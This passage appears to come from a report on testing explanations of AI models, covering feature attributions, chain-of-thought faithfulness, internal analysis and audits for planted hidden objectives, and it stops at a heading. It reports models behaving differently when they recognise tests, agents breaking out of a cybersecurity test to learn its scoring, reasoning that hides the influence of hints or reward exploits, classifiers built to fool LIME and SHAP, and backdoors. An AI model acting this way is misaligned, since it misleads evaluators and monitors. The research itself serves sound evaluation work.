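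If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured failure rate can be too high or too low. An agent may carry out a harmful task because the situation looks simulated, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. It may also behave more carefully than it would in real use. Suppose a model recognises half of all test cases and behaves perfectly in them, but fails in 4 percent of the others. The laboratory will measure a failure rate of 2 percent, while the rate in real use may be 4 percent. More trials would make the measurement more precise without correcting the error, and a second laboratory using the same artificial tasks would confirm the wrong figure.

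Agents may also look for a test's scoring rules. After OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found in August that they had apparently been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, partly so that models are less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Some of their simulated tools did not accept commands that the real tools accept. A laboratory can also run the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, and report the difference. If the success rate changes, the artificial test is a poor guide to real use. If it stays the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so the laboratory also needs to compare the results with records from actual use.

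## Testing whether a feature attribution describes the model

Explanations are harder to check than attacks because testers usually have no independent record of which features the model used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

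### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest feature attribution uses the same gradient as the attacks on image classifiers. It scores each input by how much the output would change if that input changed very slightly. For a photograph, the scores form a picture called a saliency map.

Gradients can miss features that matter. Suppose a loan score rises with income up to 3,000 euros a month and then levels off. For an applicant who earns 4,000 euros the gradient is zero, although income clearly helped. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input b to the actual input x:

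$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + t(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

If the path starts from an income of zero, it includes the stretch where the score rises, so income gets credit.

LIME needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies x′ of the input, runs the model f on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

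The weight π is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω penalises explanations that use many features. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the group S are known. With n features in the set N, feature i gets the credit

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

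A feature's credit is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. With 20 features there are about a million possible groups, so the widely used SHAP software estimates the credits from a sample.

### One model with two correct explanations

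The formula does not define "known", and the choice of definition can completely change the result. Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and outputs x₁. Both equal 1 for the applicant in question, and the average of each is 0.5.

The marginal definition fills in each unknown feature with values from other people, regardless of what is already known. The conditional definition uses only values that occur together with the known ones. If x₂ is known to be 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output is 1.

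| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit for x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional definition, x₁ adds 0.5 if it joins before x₂ and nothing if it joins afterwards, so its average credit is 0.25. Both calculations are correct, but the marginal credits show which inputs the model reads, while the conditional credits show which inputs carry information about its output.

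The difference can matter in law. Suppose x₁ is a district code and x₂ is the applicant's ethnicity, and the two coincide perfectly. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model reads ethnicity needs the marginal answer, which is no. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may be more interested in the conditional answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work showing that conditional values can give large credits to completely irrelevant features. This is a fault only if the credits are supposed to show what the model reads. A standard therefore has to specify which question the credits should answer before it can require them to be correct.

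Both definitions give the pair a total credit of 0.5, so reporting one figure for the pair would remove the disagreement. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail with just one group of correlated features, and argues for crediting groups in this way instead. However, an auditor can't tell from a group score which of the two inputs the model uses.

### Disagreement between methods

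In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six feature attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. On news articles, they compared the eleven words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank.

On photographs, agreement between the methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP scored patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

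Such differences don't prove that any of the methods is wrong. In a linear model that multiplies income by 2, the gradient for income is always 2, but the Shapley value for income is zero for anyone with an average income. The gradient measures how much the output changes when income changes, while the Shapley value measures how much an applicant's income moves the output away from the average.

Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between attribution methods that disagree. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. In 86 percent of the responses to a separate survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A maker could exploit this by running several methods and publishing the most flattering result.

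Requiring several methods to agree would not solve the problem either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how developers can make agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. Agreement produced this way is not evidence that the methods describe the model correctly.

### Deletion and insertion

A more direct test is to remove the features that the attribution ranks as important and measure how the model's score changes. To produce a deletion curve, the tester removes the pixels of a photograph in order of importance, a few at a time, and records the score of the original label after each step. A steep fall supports the explanation. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a steep rise supports the explanation.

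For text, researchers often test one selected group of words R instead of a whole ranking. If s is the model's score for its original answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

An attribution scores well when comprehensiveness is high, which means the model needed the selected words, and sufficiency is low, which means those words were nearly enough on their own.

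These two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In an invented example, a model scores film reviews. It starts at 0.3, adds 0.4 if the review contains "excellent" or "superb" or both, and adds 0.2 for "recommended". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Explanation | Score without the word | Comprehensiveness | Score with the word alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
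| "excellent" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "recommended" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Comprehensiveness favours "recommended", because removing "excellent" changes nothing while "superb" is still there. Sufficiency favours "excellent", because it contributes more on its own. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third measure is infidelity, which checks whether the attribution predicts how much the score changes when the input changes.

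Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value. Black is a poor choice for a photograph of a black dog, because it barely changes the pixels that matter most. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the replacement. A standard could specify one replacement, but that choice would partly determine which method ranks highest.

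Altered pictures may also confuse the model because they are unlike anything in its training data. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 77 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network trained on the altered photographs still reached 64 percent. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar. Someone running a deletion test can easily mistake this kind of failure for evidence that an explanation is faithful.

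### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.
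5. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution ranks as most important and retrains the model, so a better attribution should cause a larger fall in accuracy. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse. Two methods that compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of each photograph, then average their squares or take their variance, did far better. The experiment required 540 altered datasets, so running ROAR routinely would take a laboratory a lot of computation.

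ROAR also tests a different model from the one on sale. In the example with identical inputs, the correct explanation is that the model uses only x₁. If the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model learns to use x₂ and its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR would give the correct explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the copies have gone. That helps to reveal redundancy but doesn't show which copy the original model used.

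ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71 percent when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28 percent when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model, so the rectangle's much better score is not evidence of faithfulness, and probably arose because the rectangle hid more of the bird.

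They then blurred the maps from various attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a later version meant to reduce such distortions, it improved the average score in 78 of 81. This casts some doubt on the two methods that originally scored best. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may come from the compact shape of the removed areas.

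### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test that takes little compute. The researchers took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting at the output. After each step they computed new saliency maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

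Maps from plain gradients changed substantially, but those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed even after everything the network had learned was erased. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier. In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits. People who judge such maps by eye can therefore find them convincing even when they don't reflect what the network learned.

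The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attribution scores. The maps still look similar after randomisation if the tester ignores the signs, but their correlation falls to zero almost at once if the tester keeps them. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test on the same method and report opposite results because only one of them kept the signs.

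*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that this test favours noisy methods. Maps of pure random noise do extremely well in it, because two sets of random noise don't resemble each other.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when the later layers of a network are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it, whatever their weights are, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In some networks, shortcuts carry signals around the randomised layer, so even the outputs remain similar. When they covered parts of the images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

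The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing the randomisation test can therefore warn that a map may have little to do with the model, but the test can't be used to rank attribution methods, and passing it shows almost nothing about whether a map describes the model.

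### Planting the right answer

Another way to test explanations is to create a case where the tester knows the answer, as in those images. If only the digit in a picture determines the label, and not the shape beside it, a good attribution map should highlight the digit.

Data whose informative features are known in advance can also expose faulty tests. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy fell soon after they began removing the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75 percent of the features and reached the useful ones.

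Planting a clue in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. A network given four informative features might rely on only two. Testers can avoid this problem by writing the model by hand, but a method that explains a small handwritten model correctly may still fail on a large trained one. In the example with identical inputs, two different attributions were correct even when the model was fully known.

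Planted cases could work well as a minimum requirement in a standard. Failing one would be a clear reason to reject an explanation method, and a second laboratory could check the failure exactly.

### What attributions provably can't reveal

People often use attributions to decide what to change. If income has a positive score, they assume that earning more would improve their result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

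The proof covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get alone. A user then tries to infer something about the model near one input from the attribution. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, the worst-case values satisfy

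$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

A model whose only feature is income shows why. Completeness requires income's credit to equal the model's output minus the average output. If an applicant scores 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income gets a credit of 0.1, whether earning slightly more would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

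Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since a worst-case theorem might not reflect how attribution methods perform on the networks people actually use. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these answers by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

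The Shapley values measured something other than what the users wanted to know, which does not mean they were miscalculated. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. This assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. A laboratory can easily run a credit model 20,000 times.

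### Models built to deceive

All these tests assume that the maker is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest maker could hide discrimination. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from artificially altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these records, and their classifier used a forbidden feature when a record looked real and a harmless one when it looked altered.

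It resembles a language model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The table shows how often the deception removed the forbidden feature from first place in the explanation:

| Data | Forbidden feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal defendants | race | 100% | 84% |
| US communities and their crime rates | share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% |

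The classifiers built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions on real records as the openly biased ones. Those built to deceive SHAP did so on only 75 to 91 percent of records. The deception failed when the detector was poor, and classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP.

A laboratory could make the altered records harder to detect by filling in the missing features only with values that fit the known ones. This amounts to using the conditional definition, which can give credit to features the model never uses. The marginal definition avoids this by creating combinations of values that never occur, but a detector can use those combinations to identify altered records. Probably no setting removes both problems.

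In this experiment, an auditor could have found the discrimination without using any explanation, by counting the model's decisions for each group on real records. A conformity assessment should therefore never accept an attribution as the only evidence that a model ignores a forbidden feature.

### Toolkits, and choosing between their metrics

Software toolkits already include many of these measurements. Quantus is an open library of metrics for explanations, and a related project, MetaQuantus, examines how reliable those metrics are. OpenXAI includes two metrics that Shanklin and colleagues describe. One changes the highest-ranked features and gives a better score when the prediction changes a lot, while the other changes the remaining features and gives a better score when the prediction changes little. Two laboratories using the same data, settings and software versions should be able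 to reproduce each other's scores closely.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular faithfulness metrics. The attribution method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the designers had not documented. The survey recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a laboratory that has to pass or fail a product also needs to know which metric decides the result.

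Combining metrics doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. DeepFaith, a 2025 system that Shanklin and colleagues mention, combines ten metrics in one framework and uses it to train a program that produces explanations. Such a program should score well on those ten metrics, much as a defence tuned to AutoAttack scores well on AutoAttack. A test would need other evidence that the program's explanations are faithful.

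Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. It means that an explanation must be accurate, but doesn't specify what claim the explanation should make. They argue that the explanation's purpose must determine this, and they work through a case where the law helps determine it. US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, using an approved applicant as the reference.

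Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice giving the top two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure is wrong in the applicant's file, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

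A standard could require the maker to state a claim that a laboratory can test by running the model. The maker might state that, for 95 percent of refused applicants in a stated sample, changing the first listed factor to its value in a stated approved profile improves the score more than changing any other single factor. With ten factors, the test takes eleven runs per applicant. The standard would also need a rule for cases where either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one of them doesn't change the score, so the test would overlook both.

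### Models that are interpretable by design

Some researchers reply that makers should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. Slack and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations added afterwards are not necessarily faithful. In a short decision tree or a points table, the explanation is the model itself. Banks have long used points tables, known as scorecards, so this is a realistic option for credit decisions. Different assessors can recalculate a decision by hand and get the same answer.

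The reply works well for faithfulness but does not solve the problem of correlated features. If x₂ always equals x₁, the formulas x₁, x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ give identical predictions. Each describes its own model perfectly, but retraining on slightly different data could replace one with another, and the applicant would get a different reason for the same decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every feature in order). Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but only by leaving the correlated features tied.

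Readable models also don't yet cover every task. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate, and nobody can write a short points table for recognising photographs. Designers have instead built networks that produce an attribution as part of their calculation. *Sum-of-Parts* does this with groups of features, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does it with patches of an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* still puts its maps through the weight-randomisation test, and they changed considerably. Random noise passes that test easily, so this is weak evidence that the maps describe the model. Such a network is also still far too complex to check by hand.

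Discrimination through a correlated feature can go unnoticed even in a readable model. If a scorecard deducts ten points for living in a certain district, anyone can see the deduction, but not that nearly everyone in the district belongs to the same ethnic group. An auditor needs applicant data to find that out.

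## Testing explanations of language models: stated reasoning and internal analysis

Language models are too complex to check by hand, but unlike a scorecard they can describe their reasoning in words. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not accurately record what the model did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. About 22 percent relied on the steps as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

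Explanations can also come from analysing the model's internals, and these can contradict its stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internal analysis showed that it had partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

### The planted-hint test

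The usual test of stated reasoning creates a case where the tester knows one cause of the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
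3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the remaining cases in which it does. Because only the hint has changed, the tester has independent evidence, which is usually missing for feature attributions.

That evidence isn't perfect, because a model may also change its answer by chance. Suppose it switches to the hinted option in 20 percent of cases but would have done so in 2 percent without any hint. The hint then had no influence in one in ten of the counted cases, so even a model that acknowledged the hint every time it had an influence would score only about 90 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model first answers correctly, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. A laboratory could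 also repeat the question without the hint and count how often the answer switches anyway.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used an early version, arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, according to Barez and colleagues, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

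In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that the stated reasoning is complete. Models that learned through further training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

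Young's scores from early 2026 are much higher, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge applied a broader criterion. None of these would mean that the original model's reasoning had become more faithful.

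### The judge changes the score

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The first was to search for telling phrases and send the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The second was to use a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
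| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The phrase search accepted any clear mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The two methods can easily disagree when a model's reasoning mentions the professor's opinion, says it will be checked, and then gives arguments for the same option. With the professor hint, 883 cases passed the phrase search but not Claude Sonnet 4's assessment, and only two did the reverse.

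The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Of the twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B comes first under one judge and seventh under the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to check the verdicts against, so the experiment can't show which judge is more accurate. Human labels would help only after someone decided whether a passing mention counts.

The mix of hints also affects the result. Under Claude Sonnet 4, the average is 63.3 percent rather than 69.7 percent if each of the five kinds of hint counts equally, because the hints that changed the most answers were also among those that models acknowledged most often. A standard would have to fix the weights or set a separate limit for each kind of hint.

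A standardised test would also have to specify whether to examine the model's reasoning, its final answer or both. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. If a product shows only the answer, a high score for the reasoning is weak evidence of how good an explanation its customers receive.

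### Hints that arrive through a tool

An agent may pick up a misleading cue from an email or a web page. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models a question along with evidence of a person's preferences, such as political views, that might affect the answer. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool. In some cases it stated the preference, and in others the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

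Gema and colleagues counted the cases in which the answer followed the preference and the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. They excluded cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those for which the reasoning states the decision, then

$$\text{hidden influence} = F\,(1 - V)$$

A model that follows the preference in half of all cases and discloses this in 80 percent of those cases has a hidden influence of 10 percent. So does a model that follows the preference in only a tenth of cases but never discloses it. A test that reports only V makes the second model look far worse, although users of either model are equally likely to receive an answer that was slanted without disclosure.

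All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, even though its wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A second judge confirmed these comparisons but gave different absolute rates. A laboratory that plants hints only in the user's message will therefore probably overestimate how much an agent's reasoning reveals in practice.

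### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it marked at least 80 percent of the cases as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings and 60 percent in one, so the written steps had often contributed to the answer.

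They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, one of the models mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for about 90 percent of the questions. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of attempts would score 89 percent on this measure if the attempts were independent, so the result can greatly overstate how often a user, who normally sees one attempt, would see the hint mentioned. More attempts barely helped when the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares, so some influences seem to stay out of the text however many times the reasoning is sampled.

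Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" should mean. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for C, and then to choose C because of that argument. The argument would meet this definition but fail the hint test. An engineer who wants to know whether correcting a step will correct the answer needs the information-flow test, while a loan applicant who wants to know whether their postcode influenced the decision needs the hint test.

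Barez and colleagues require more than either. In their definition, the reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on each step, and the account must include every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.

A model's stated reasoning can also help a monitor catch misbehaviour even when it is incomplete, as long as signs of misbehaviour appear in it often enough. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which noted that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. For example, a model that can't work out a complicated break-in internally has to write down its plan, where a monitor can read it.

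How much a model's reasoning helps a monitor depends on the monitor and the task. Gema and colleagues gave two AI monitors the models' transcripts with and without the reasoning, and asked them to detect answers that followed a preference. The reasoning helped the older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the cue came from. It detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the cue was in the user's message.

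The argument from necessity also weakens as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor. A laboratory could measure the change by checking which tasks each model can complete when it has to answer immediately.

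Makers could also train a model to mention hints. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others. A model trained this way might learn to name professors and answer keys without mentioning any influence the test doesn't cover.

### Testing a claimed mechanism

Internal analysis aims to explain a model's behaviour without relying on its stated reasoning. Each layer of a language model contains many thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's internal state.

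Many researchers concluded that neurons were too muddled to study individually, since one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations a as a sum of a few learned features:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here d_i is the direction that represents feature i, f_i is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A circuit is a group of neurons or features and the connections between them that together perform a particular task.

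A label such as "postcode" for a component of a model is a guess until someone changes the component and observes the effect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out three criteria for a claimed internal representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts.

In an invented example, an analyst claims that 50 neurons carry an applicant's postcode into a model's loan decisions. Changing the postcode in the application reverses 100 of 1,000 decisions. The analyst predicts that leaving the application unchanged but giving the 50 neurons the values they would have had with the other postcode will reverse at least 80 of those 100. The laboratory runs this test, and 85 reverse. Swapping the values of 50 randomly chosen neurons that are equally active reverses three. Swapping the values of the analyst's 50 neurons does not change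 the effect of income on the decisions.

This is good evidence for the claim, and another laboratory with the same model and applications can repeat the test almost exactly. If few decisions had reversed, the claim might still have been partly right, because other neurons could carry the same information. Deletion tests have the same problem when two words in a review convey the same meaning. Swapping in values from a real application is safer than setting neurons to zero, which may put the model in a state that never occurs in use.

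Researchers can also use interventions to check a model's stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but internal analysis indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Someone reading only the derivation would have had to notice the invented arithmetic to detect this.

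*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an instrument for reading such hidden steps. The lens lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including ones that never appear in its output. The researchers also intervened on these concepts. Three months later, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presented a version that more reliably found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning. An inspector using the July version might therefore have missed something that the October version would find.

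### Known answers and simple baselines

Benchmarks with known answers can show whether such instruments work. MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods can locate known intermediate values inside a model, and sparse autoencoder features did no better on it than plain neurons. Using SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that improvements on the usual measures of sparse autoencoders didn't reliably improve results on practical tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an explanation needs no more neurons than autoencoder features.

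Neurons don't always beat simpler methods either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. A laboratory that only wants to detect harmful text should therefore probably train a classifier and keep internal analysis for questions about causes.

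### Audits for a planted objective

Some researchers test a whole investigation rather than a single tool. They train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth team that could only send the model prompts did not. With so few teams, skill may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that an inspector limited to the customer's interface is at a serious disadvantage.

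*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to a benchmark that tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also used models with planted faults, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They compared each neuron before and after the training that planted the fault, and the differences helped an auditor find the fault.

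That comparison shows why planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. A researcher usually plants the objective in a short, narrow round of extra training and has a copy of the model from just before. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A natural objective may have developed gradually during the main training, in which case there is no clean copy for comparison. It may also be vague or appear only in rare situations, while a planted one usually fits into one sentence. Auditors testing a model with a planted objective also know that there is something to find.

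A standard could deal with that last advantage by including models with nothing planted in them. An auditor who reports a hidden objective in half of the harmless models isn't much use, even if they find every planted one. Success on planted cases would still be only a minimum qualification. If an auditor who found nine out of ten planted objectives finds none in a commercial product, the chance that the product has one hasn't necessarily fallen by 90 percent.

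### Neurons, features or directions?

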